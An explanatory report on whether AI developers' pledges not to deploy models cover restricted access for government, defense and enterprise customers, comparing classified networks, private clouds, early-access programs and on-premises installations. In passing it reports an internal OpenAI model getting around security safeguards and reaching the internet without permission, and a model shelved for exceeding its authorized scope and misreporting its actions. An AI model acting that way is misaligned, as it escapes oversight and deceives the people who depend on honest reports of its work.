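# Restricted AI deployments to government, defense and enterprise partners, and whether pledges not to deploy cover them

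## What a pledge not to deploy promises

A no-deploy pledge is a promise by an AI developer not to deploy a given model, or a class of models, outright or until certain conditions hold. A company can make this promise alone, in its own safety policy, or jointly with rivals. Developers usually make such pledges because they fear that a very capable model could cause harm, through misuse or by acting on its own, before anyone knows how to make it safe. Rivals also have a competitive reason to promise jointly, since a company that holds back alone may lose customers to one that doesn't.

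What such a pledge covers depends on the meaning of "deploy", which two of the main pledges leave undefined. In ordinary speech, deploying a model means putting it to use. But a company could read its pledge more narrowly, as a promise not to offer the model to the public, and still let a defense agency or a few large businesses use it. People disagree about whether that would break the promise.

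### How developers offer a model

Training a large model produces its weights, a very long list of numbers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describes them as the learned settings that make up the model's digital "brain". Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, so developers who sell access tend to guard them closely.

A developer usually keeps a model's weights on servers it owns or rents, and customers never receive the model itself. They type questions into an app, or their software sends them through a programming interface, which lets one program call on another, and only the answers come back. The developer can therefore record requests, block dangerous ones and close accounts. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, provides for automatic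 filters that block dangerous requests and for exempting some trusted users from them. Because the developer controls accounts, it can also serve some customers and refuse everyone else.

Four kinds of access need separate names:

- **General release** means making a model available to anyone who signs up or pays, or publishing its weights for anyone to download.
- **Restricted deployment** means making a model available for real use to selected outside customers while the public cannot get it.
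- **Internal use** is use by the developer's own staff and systems, for example to write code or run experiments.
- **Evaluation access** is access that outsiders get so that they can test the model, and not so that it can do their work for them.

Whether access counts as evaluation or restricted deployment depends on its purpose, and the same access can serve both purposes. A bank that tries a model for a month to see whether the model can find flaws in its software is running a test. If the bank then fixes the flaws the model found, it has also used the model to improve its software.

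Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, drew similar distinctions. It required intensive red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, for systems open to general access. For internal use, safety testing and "deployments to sufficiently trusted users", it asked for access controls and monitoring instead. At least in that passage, the company used the word "deployments" for access limited to selected users.

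### What developers have promised

The pledge with the most signatories is the set of Frontier AI Safety Commitments that the UK government announced in May 2024, on the opening day of a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies had agreed to them, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese firm Zhipu.ai. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute later put the number of signatories at 20.

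Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company sets thresholds, the levels of severe risk it would consider intolerable without adequate mitigation, and explains them in a public safety framework. It continues to develop and deploy a model only if it judges that the remaining risk stays below those thresholds. "In the extreme", if no mitigation can keep the risk below the thresholds, the companies pledge "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" (quoted from AGORA's unofficial archive copy).

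This no-deploy pledge is broad, since it also covers development. It is voluntary, and each company decides for itself whether the condition holds. The closing paragraph defines "frontier AI" and "home governments" but not "deploy", and the rest of the wording can be read as either ruling out restricted deployments or allowing them. The phrase "at all" suggests that no customer should get the model, however trustworthy. Yet the companies may consider "deployment contexts" when they define their thresholds, so a company could plausibly conclude that a model is too risky for the public but acceptable for a short list of vetted customers. The condition for withholding the model altogether would then never be met.

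Anthropic once made a firmer promise, which its summary of the 2024 policy described as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". That commitment applied whatever other companies did. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may end up less safe.

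In version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026, the promises to hold back are in Appendix A, and they depend on evidence about competitors. They concern "highly capable" models. Roughly, these are models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that have helped to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic promises to delay in two situations:

- It has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
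- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety case. It will then delay until its own precautions match theirs.

In a third situation, a competitor adopts a better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

The two promises to delay are heavily conditional no-deploy pledges. Neither applies if Anthropic is level with a careless rival. The company also concedes that it will often lack the evidence to tell whether either situation has arisen and will then have to rely on its own judgment. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but this expresses willingness and commits it to very little.

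Neither Anthropic's policy nor the Seoul text defines "deploy". Anthropic refers to both "publicly deployed" and "internally deployed" models when it sets out which ones its risk reports must cover, so it seems to count use by its own staff as deployment. Some statutes define the term, but a voluntary pledge need not follow them.

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra was different because the company held back one model for its own reasons and promised nothing about the next. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed on September 28, 2026 that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Users of ChatGPT and of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, would otherwise have had it in October. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala,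 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's safety head, explained that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within its authorized scope and one about reporting the actions it had taken. A decision against release does not by itself settle whether staff or selected customers may use the model.

Two weeks before that, the heads of the leading American laboratories had called for broader restraint. On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that developers must pace the most advanced models. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed it within nine hours, but that it remained to be seen whether they agreed on what "slow" means. Amodei also said that how much to slow should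 depend on American companies' lead over Chinese ones, a condition similar to those in Anthropic's Appendix A.

The most definite commitment that week was about inspection. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, and that Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Kitson's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, disclosed that the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks. The executives stated a direction and promised inspectors some access, but they did not make a no-deploy pledge, since they named no model or class of models that they would withhold.

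The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed on September 29, doesn't commit the companies to withholding a model either. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general.) Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to four layers of checks: internal controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team to test those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee them all (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump described it as morally binding, while Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

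The newest steps concern training. On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, until at least January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had delayed training of its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Anthropic will also try out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research meant to improve later ones, which is a promise to refrain from only one kind of internal use.

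Delaying the training of a future model does not affect who may use existing models, and press accounts did not always distinguish a training delay from a pause in release. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) matches Lotz's account, whereas Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) described a pause in the "general release" of new advanced models. A company that paused only general release could still supply selected customers.

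As of early December 2026, no joint pledge to withhold models appears to have followed the September statements. The Seoul commitments are still the closest thing to one.

### Why a promise to refrain is harder to check

Verification means that someone other than the promiser checks whether a promise is being kept. This can be fairly easy when the promise is to do something. If Anthropic says that outside evaluators have badges and desks, a doubter can ask the evaluators. The company also has good reason to provide proof, because it wants the credit.

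A company that has pledged not to deploy a model has no product it can show as proof. An inspector might find no trace of the model in the company's public products, but it could still be running for a customer under a private contract, perhaps under another name. Repeated searches that find nothing therefore can't fully prove that the company has kept its pledge, although finding a single such customer would prove a breach.

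How easily a rival can check a pledge not to deploy depends on what "deploy" covers. If it means only general release, the rival can check by trying to open an account, since a product offered to everyone is nearly impossible to hide. If it also covers restricted deployment, the pledge forbids more but is harder to check, because the rival would need to know about confidential contracts and about computer networks it cannot enter.

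In arguing for an international speed limit on models that improve themselves, Amodei compared it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. The comparison is less reassuring for limits on access, which would be harder to verify because missiles are large and can be kept in only so many places, whereas access to a model may require only a password.

The Seoul commitments also allow some secrecy. Signatories promise public transparency except where it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. They should still share more detail with trusted parties such as their home governments. A government may therefore know of an arrangement that is hidden from rival companies and the public.

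A firm that cannot tell whether a rival is keeping their joint pledge has to consider that it may be holding back alone. Much the same worry led Anthropic to make its promises conditional.

### Two firms and a capability line

Suppose two developers, firm A and firm B, promise each other not to deploy any model above a certain capability line. The line is clear, and both firms agree on which models are above it. Like the real pledges, theirs does not define "deploy".

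Firm A then trains a model above the line. It offers nothing to the public, but it gives the model to four sorts of recipient:

1. An outside evaluator, which tests the model for dangerous abilities.
2. Twenty companies in a preview, which use the model for their own work through A's servers.
3. A defense agency, which uses the model on a classified network.
4. A bank, which receives a copy of the weights and runs the model on its own servers.

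As defined earlier, the evaluator has evaluation access and the other recipients have restricted deployments. These labels alone shouldn't settle whether A's pledge covers those deployments, because A may well reply that its pledge was only ever about the public.

The cases also differ in how much A can see and stop. It can monitor what the twenty companies ask of the model and cut any of them off within an afternoon. It may never learn what the defense agency does with the model. Once the bank has the weights, A depends largely on the contract and any technical restrictions it built in beforehand. Firm B is withholding its own strongest model from customers, and it won't know about any of these arrangements unless somebody tells it.

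## How selected customers get a model the public cannot use

Developers give selected customers access to models through four main channels: classified government networks, private cloud instances, early-access programs and on-premises installations. These channels overlap, since a defense agency or a company in a preview may use a model through a cloud provider. A developer's ability to see and stop its customers' work depends mostly on whose machines run the model and what the contract allows.

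These channels also carry models that the public can already use. Government networks, in particular, often run these models or adapted versions of them. The channels work the same way for models the public cannot use, so these cases show what a developer could do with a model it had promised to withhold.

### Classified government networks

Governments commonly do classified work on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the internet. An analyst on one can't reach the servers behind ChatGPT or Claude, so someone, often a cloud provider, has to put a copy of the model inside the network. Microsoft and Amazon both run separate data centers for secret and top-secret government work. The provider loads the model's weights onto machines there, and analysts send their prompts to those machines over the classified network.

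In May 2024, more than a year after the public could first use OpenAI's GPT-4, Microsoft put the model in an air-gapped, top-secret section of its Azure cloud, as DefenseScoop reported in *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use*. Pentagon officials could not use it until it had accreditation, a formal decision that a system is secure enough for a given class of information. Microsoft (2025) dated the authorizations of its OpenAI service for secret and top-secret work to early 2025, some eight or nine months after the installation. By then the government was clearing a newer model, GPT-4o, according to DefenseScoop. Microsoft has since announced *GPT 5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government*, covering both its secret and top-secret clouds.

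The Defense Department sorts cloud systems into "Impact Levels". DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* describes the three that matter most here:

- **Impact Level 5** is the highest level for sensitive information that is not classified.
- **Impact Level 6** is the standard for classified data in the department's cloud systems. In practice this means information up to secret.
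- **Impact Level 7** covers top-secret and other highly sensitive information. It is only a semi-official term, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

The levels concern how well a system protects the information people put into it, not whether the model is too dangerous to deploy. A model could therefore run on a fully accredited network and still exceed the threshold in a pledge not to deploy.

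Approval can take months even for unclassified work. On February 9, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that it would put a custom version of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, which handles information up to Impact Level 5. The product went live on August 31, after what *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) describes as months of security testing.

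Anthropic sells other Claude models to the public, but it built the Claude Gov models only for US national security customers. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* reported in June 2025 that the models could work in top-secret settings. Agencies were already using them by then, and Anthropic said that only people who work in such classified environments could have access. The company had adapted the models to refuse less often when handling classified material and to do better at languages and dialects that matter to national security.

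Much more about how Claude Gov works later emerged from a lawsuit Anthropic filed after the Pentagon labeled the company a risk to the military's supply chain, in a dispute over limits on military use. In August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Defense Department had used Claude Gov since March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic's role in a deployment was to provide the model to the department or a main contractor, and after that it could not "access, alter, or shut down" the model.

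Anthropic also could not read the department's prompts. A monitor inside the system gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything. The company's usage policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but only by contract. The court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy, so it would probably have learned of a violation only if someone told it.

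These findings rest largely on Anthropic's own statements to the court. The government had good reason to dispute those statements, because it had argued that Anthropic could interfere with its models during military operations, but it offered no evidence against them. S&P Global reported that the government also conceded at a hearing that it had no evidence Anthropic could update a model on Pentagon systems without the department's consent, although it said an audit was under way.

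In a deployment like this, the developer's training still affects how the model behaves. A model trained to refuse certain requests keeps that tendency wherever it runs, because the tendency is in the weights. This can frustrate government users. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

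A model on a classified network does not change by itself. The court noted that Anthropic can't patch Claude as a software company would patch a program, and has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one. Cloud providers and the department then test the replacement by giving it prompts that resemble real work and comparing its behavior with baselines from other tests and with human answers. Anthropic responds to their feedback but does not supervise the testing.

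Operators of air-gapped networks generally bring in the new files on storage media they have inspected, or through one-way links that let data in but not out. A developer can therefore supply a new model without getting a connection that would let it monitor the old one.

OpenAI says it negotiated a contract that leaves it more control. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, describes a deployment that runs only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices (machines in the field, such as drones). OpenAI runs its own safety systems there, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that look for prohibited uses. Engineers with security clearances help the government on site, and cleared safety researchers stay involved. OpenAI can end the contract if the government breaks its terms. The company added in March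 that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement.

If this works as described, OpenAI can notice and respond to misuse on a classified network, which Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov. But the description comes from OpenAI, and few outsiders could check it. Dario Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a memo to Anthropic's staff, which the court quoted from press reports. He was not neutral, as he wrote the memo within hours of the Pentagon breaking with Anthropic and signing with OpenAI.

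Google's agreement seems to give the government more control than OpenAI's does. The Pentagon gets access to Google's models through an API on air-gapped networks, The Next Web reported. Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), which drew on reporting by The Information. A rival that knows only that a deployment is classified therefore can't tell how much control the developer has kept.

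**The 2026 agreements.** The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, published on May 1, 2026, announced deals with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Some of these companies supply models, and others mainly supply computing infrastructure. A department spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were still finalizing their contracts, and the department gave no date for the models' availability.

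Removing a model from classified systems can be slow too. On February 27, 2026, the government ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. On September 10, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that users of Maven, a military data system built by Palantir, had switched to newer versions of ChatGPT and to Grok. The military kept using Claude for half a year after deciding to stop. Neither side had tried to cut off the service overnight, however, so this case doesn't show what would happen if a developer demanded its model back.

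A deployment that excludes the public can still reach more people than many commercial products do. The Pentagon counted more than 1.3 million users on its unclassified GenAI.mil platform in the first five months. It doesn't seem to have said how many people use AI on its classified networks.

Those users don't necessarily get a better tool than the public has. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems, partly because GenAI.mil didn't let the official connect the model to other software or an email inbox.

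### Private cloud instances

A private cloud instance is a copy of a model that a cloud provider runs for one customer in a separate part of its data centers. The classified clouds isolate the model much more strictly. A commercial instance usually has some connection to outside networks, but it can give a bank or a hospital more control over its data than a shared service does.

On a shared service, many customers' requests go to the same pool of machines. A customer who wants separation can reserve some of the provider's computing capacity. In the strictest version, nobody else uses those machines. In looser versions, customers share machines, but software keeps their data apart. The customer can also connect over a private link, so its prompts don't cross the public internet.

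In all of these versions, the weights normally stay with the cloud provider, so the customer can use the model but can't copy it. This restriction on copying distinguishes a private cloud instance from firm A's deal with its bank in the running example.

Businesses often ask to hold their own encryption keys, the secret codes that make stored data readable. If a bank holds the key to its stored prompts and answers, it can withdraw the key so that the cloud provider can no longer read them. This protects stored data, but a model can't ordinarily work on encrypted text, so the machine has to decrypt each prompt before the model can answer it. Some newer processors keep data encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip, which makes it much harder for the provider's staff to read it.

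Customer-held encryption keys protect the customer's privacy, but they can make the developer's job harder. A bank, for example, can lock the records needed to check afterwards whether it misused the model.

The cloud provider runs the machines, so it knows who the customer is and how much computing the customer uses. Whether it can also read the prompts depends on the contract and the technical protections. The model's developer may see less. Amazon's Bedrock service, which offers models from many companies, has traditionally run them in accounts that the developers can't enter, so the developers don't see customers' prompts. A developer that sells through a cloud provider may then depend on that provider to notice misuse.

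Only vetted customers can use Anthropic's Mythos models, its strongest for cybersecurity and biology. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, these customers must by default let the company keep their data for 30 days so that it can monitor for misuse. This conflicts with the "zero data retention" agreements many businesses have negotiated, under which the developer doesn't store their prompts and answers.

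Anthropic's solution is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that keeps prompts and answers in the customer's own storage, where an automated monitor checks them. How much Anthropic would learn about a customer's work depends on what the monitor reports back. Until the system is available, some security customers who already have zero data retention can keep it while they use Mythos 5.2, so even for this model Anthropic doesn't always have a month of records to search.

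OpenAI is exploring similar arrangements. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it said it was working with enterprise customers on privacy-preserving ways to detect misuse and on safety controls that customers would operate themselves. Customer-operated controls would go further than Anthropic's arrangement if customers could decide what to report, because OpenAI would then be relying on the party it wanted to check.

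**Who can switch it off.** A developer can usually stop a cloud provider from offering its model if the contract allows it. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended two of its models for every user, and when it restored one, it also had to restore access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Those services had many customers, but a business that pays for its own instance may well ask for a notice period, which the developer would have to wait out before withdrawing the model.

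How many people can use an instance also depends on the contract. An instance may serve a single team, but if a bank builds the model into its phone app, millions of people could send it requests without being the developer's customers or knowing which model answers them.

### Early-access programs

An early-access program gives vetted customers a model before general release, or instead of it. It is the simplest of the four channels to implement. The model stays on servers run by the developer or its cloud partners, and only approved accounts can use it. The developer can therefore start a program quickly and add or remove customers without moving the model's weights.

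Anthropic began Project Glasswing, the best-known program of this kind, on April 7, 2026, when it gave selected organizations a model called Claude Mythos Preview. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws, an ability that would help attackers as much as defenders. Anthropic said it wanted to give defenders a head start.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also received access. The launch partners were to use the model for defensive security, and Anthropic promised to share what it learned with the rest of the industry.

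This was a commercial service as well as a safety program. Anthropic charged $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it produced. A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. The company set aside up to $100 million in credits, so many participants probably paid little at first. Participants could use the model through Anthropic's programming interface or through Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services.

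Anthropic reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that the partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 serious security flaws by early June. Some also used it to write fixes and to check new software before release. Anthropic called this a "research preview", but it was a restricted deployment by the definitions in the previous section.

On June 2 Anthropic invited about 150 more organizations from more than 15 countries, bringing the total to around 200. The new organizations included power, water and healthcare providers, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organizations would eventually need the most advanced cybersecurity tools. A program of that size would still vet its members, but it would be far larger than a preview for 50.

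On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it, for defensive work.

Three days later Anthropic suspended both, after a US government order barred foreign nationals from using them. Quartz reported that the company had roughly 90 minutes' notice. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone. The company could identify its customers, but not which of their employees were foreign. The episode shows that a developer can quickly close access to a model it hosts, but may know little about the people using an approved account.

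Mythos 5 became available again on June 26 to a set of US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) cites an anonymous source, quoted by Reuters, who said more than 100 companies and institutions would have access, many of them large corporations. Partners abroad had to wait. Fable 5 became available to the public again on July 1.

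Whether general release followed therefore depends on what counts as the same model. Mythos Preview has stayed restricted, and AWS's *Claude Mythos Preview* lists it only as a "gated research preview". The later Mythos models are also still restricted, almost eight months after the program began. But the public has been able to use the model underneath Mythos 5 with safeguards since June, except during the suspension.

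The latest pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, also share a model. On one test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, and attributes the gap to tasks that trigger Fable's safeguards. The public mainly lacks access to the model for sensitive work in cybersecurity and biology. A pledge that covers a "model" should specify whether it means the weights or a version with particular safeguards, because in cases like this the definition determines whether the pledge applies.

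Security teams and life scientists can now apply for access to Mythos through two verification programs. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic charges from $8 for every million tokens a customer sends and from $40 for every million the model produces, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview.

**The GPT-5.6 preview.** OpenAI's program was smaller and much shorter. On June 26, 2026, it opened its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, at the Trump administration's request. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) put the number at roughly 20 and said OpenAI had not named them. The models were Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna.

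Partners could use the models through OpenAI's API and Codex, but not in ChatGPT. Quartz, citing Bloomberg, reported that the models were also available through Amazon Bedrock. OpenAI published Sol's prices on the first day of the preview, as it would for an ordinary product. Sol cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens.

OpenAI had far more oversight of the preview than a developer has of a classified copy. Classifiers checked answers on sensitive cybersecurity and biology topics as the model produced them. If they detected a likely violation, the system could pause while a larger model reviewed the conversation, and could withhold the answer. Suspicious activity could also lead OpenAI to review other conversations from the same account. The partners were also testing the product, because one purpose of the preview was to find out whether these safeguards interfered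 with legitimate work.

OpenAI had said from the start that it planned a general release, and one followed within weeks. A thread on its developer forum, *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, gave the date as July 9, 13 days after the preview began. OpenAI later listed Sol as part of its paid ChatGPT plans and Luna as the default model for free users.

The two programs would look very different to a firm that had exchanged no-deploy pledges with the developer. The GPT-5.6 preview gave about 20 customers a lead of roughly two weeks. Glasswing's members have had, for most of a year, abilities that the public still can't freely use. But in the programs' first week, an outsider could not have told from the technical setup which one would be brief.

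### On-premises installations

In an on-premises installation, the developer or a partner delivers the model's weights in some form, and the model runs on hardware that the customer owns or controls. Companies choose this when they want to keep their data on their own systems or need the model to keep working without an outside connection.

The simplest case involves models whose weights are already public. The Pentagon is interested in these models too. Emil Michael told CNBC, according to DefenseScoop, that the May 2026 agreements included open-source suppliers as well as companies with proprietary models. But a private copy of a public model is not a restricted deployment. The harder cases are those in which a developer gives the weights to only one customer.

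**National laboratories.** In January 2025, OpenAI said it would work with Microsoft to put o1 or another o-series reasoning model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Researchers from the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories were to share the supercomputer. All three laboratories work on nuclear weapons, among other things, so they have strong reasons to keep their prompts off a company's servers. The public could already use o1, but the same arrangement would work for an unreleased model.

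A laboratory can give many people access to a model without having its own copy. In July 2025 Anthropic said that Lawrence Livermore would expand its use of Claude to more than 10,000 scientists and other staff. That was a hosted service. Hosting leaves the developer in a much stronger position because it never has to hand over the weights.

**Sealed appliances.** A developer may be willing to install its model in a customer's building but not to let the customer copy it. The developer can deliver the weights encrypted, on hardware that decrypts them only inside a protected part of the processor. The system releases the key only after checking that the machine is running approved software. The customer can then send prompts to the model but can't easily extract it.

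Since 2025, Google's Distributed Cloud product has let customers run Gemini, its main family of models, in their own data centers, including on air-gapped networks. Google and the chipmaker NVIDIA have described how encryption inside NVIDIA's processors can protect both the customer's prompts and Google's model. The customer has the hardware on its premises but doesn't get a file of model weights that it could take elsewhere.

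Such protection reduces the risk of copying but does not eliminate it. A customer can study the appliance for months, out of the developer's sight, and might find a flaw in its hardware or software. The developer could also program the appliance to stop working unless it gets a new license every month. This would restore some power to withdraw access, but a military customer may refuse an appliance that its supplier can disable this way.

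**An ordinary copy.** Firm A's bank faces fewer obstacles because it received the weights themselves. It can run them for as long as it likes, keep all the logs and train the model further, which might remove the refusals that firm A trained into it. Firm A could sue if it learned of a breach of contract, but it could not take the model back. If someone stole the bank's copy, changing a password would not stop the thief from using it.

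No leading developer appears to have announced giving a business such an unprotected copy of a model it was withholding from the public as too dangerous. Claude Gov comes closest among the documented cases, because its developer also could not see the prompts or shut the model down. But Claude Gov went to cleared government users, and cloud providers took part in its deployment.

### The channels compared

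The classified channel has two rows in this table because Claude Gov and OpenAI's agreement leave the developer with very different powers. The other rows show the usual arrangement, which a particular contract may change.

| Channel | Who holds the weights | Who runs the hardware | Who sees the logs | Who can withdraw access | How many people can use the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified network: Claude Gov | Anthropic, and the government or its contractors | Cloud providers or contractors serving the government | The government and perhaps its contractors, but not Anthropic | The government; Anthropic can't shut the model down | Cleared staff; no published total |
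| Classified network: OpenAI's agreement | OpenAI and probably a cloud provider | Probably a cloud provider | The government; OpenAI says its own systems and cleared staff can check use | The government, or OpenAI if the government breaks the contract | Cleared staff; no published total |
| Private cloud instance | The developer and the cloud provider | The cloud provider | The customer; the provider and developer only as far as the contract allows | The provider or the developer, perhaps after a notice period | One customer's staff, or millions if the customer builds the model into a product |
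| Early-access program | The developer and any cloud partners | The developer or its cloud partners | Usually the developer, for a limited time, and the customer | The developer, within hours | Staff of about 20 organizations (GPT-5.6) or about 200 (Glasswing in June 2026) |
| On-premises: sealed appliance | The developer; the customer has an encrypted copy | The customer, or a supplier on the customer's premises | The customer | The customer; the developer only if the appliance needs a renewed license | Whoever the customer admits, within the limits of the hardware |
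| On-premises: ordinary copy of the weights | The developer and the customer | The customer | The customer | The customer; the developer can only go to court | Whoever the customer admits, and anyone who obtains a copy |

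## The view that restricted access is compatible with a pledge

On this view, firm A keeps its promise to firm B for as long as the public can't use the model. One argument for it is that "deploy" is shorthand for releasing a product to the public. Another is that developers hold models back to prevent harm, and giving a model to a few well-chosen users may prevent harm too. The first argument would permit almost any private sale, while the second permits only access that reduces danger or at least doesn't add to it.

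### The argument from wording

Software companies have long distinguished previews from "general availability", the point at which any customer can buy a product. When a company says a product isn't out yet, people don't assume that no customer has tried it. Firm A could reasonably reply that by "deploy" it meant general availability, and that firm B, being in the same business, should have understood this.

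People debated a similar question in April 2026. Anthropic's policy at the time required it to publish a discussion of the risks when it "publicly" deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report, a regular account of the dangers its models pose. Anthropic published the discussion for Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, but by then some partners in Project Glasswing had been using the model for several weeks. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a forum post, argued that the partners' access was already a public deployment, so the discussion came late. One commenter replied that the natural test is whether members of the general public can use the model, which they could not at that point.

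The dispute was about a duty to report, and Anthropic had said its policy did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview from the public. But the same ambiguity would arise under a pledge not to deploy.

The current policy, version 3.4, still uses the categories "publicly deployed" and "internally deployed" without defining either. Anthropic promises that its Risk Reports will cover all publicly deployed models. They will also cover an internally deployed model if Anthropic has determined that it could pose risks from automated AI research and high-stakes misalignment well beyond those of models in earlier reports. High-stakes misalignment means that a model people rely on heavily works against their interests.

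Suppose Anthropic gave a new model to twenty outside companies and no other customers. By the commenter's test, the model would not be publicly deployed. The partners' use wouldn't make it internally deployed either, since they are not part of Anthropic. Anthropic's own staff would almost certainly use the model too, which would make it internally deployed, but Anthropic would then have to report on it only if it raised one of those two risks. A model that was worrying only because it could help someone make a biological weapon would not meet that condition, so Anthropic could supply it to partners for months without having to publish a Risk Report on it, though it could choose to.

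This would mean that a model got less public scrutiny because outsiders were using it, which would be odd. Anthropic does report on some models that no customer has. Its August 2026 report covered "Model 2", which seems to be stronger than the Mythos models and the company does not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Either "public" has a wider meaning than the commenter thought, or Anthropic didn't have partner-only models in mind when it drafted the rule.

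Anthropic's own wording doesn't settle the matter. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and test results, notes that Anthropic had never before published such a card without making the model "generally commercially available". Yet the card also quotes the rule about public deployments when explaining why Anthropic was publishing a risk discussion, and says the company had decided to "release the model to a small number of partners". The commenter suspected careless drafting, perhaps text left over from an earlier card or from a time when Anthropic still planned a general release.

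A more serious problem for the wording argument is that Anthropic would not need to write "publicly deployed" if "deploy" already meant "release to the public". Its policy also makes one officer responsible for reviewing major contracts, such as "deployment partnerships". Version 2.2, from May 2025, contrasted deploying a model publicly with "limited deployments". In all three places, Anthropic seems to have treated supplying a partner as one kind of deployment. The commenter may well be right about "publicly deployed", but the promises to delay in Appendix A of the current policy refer simply to "deployment".

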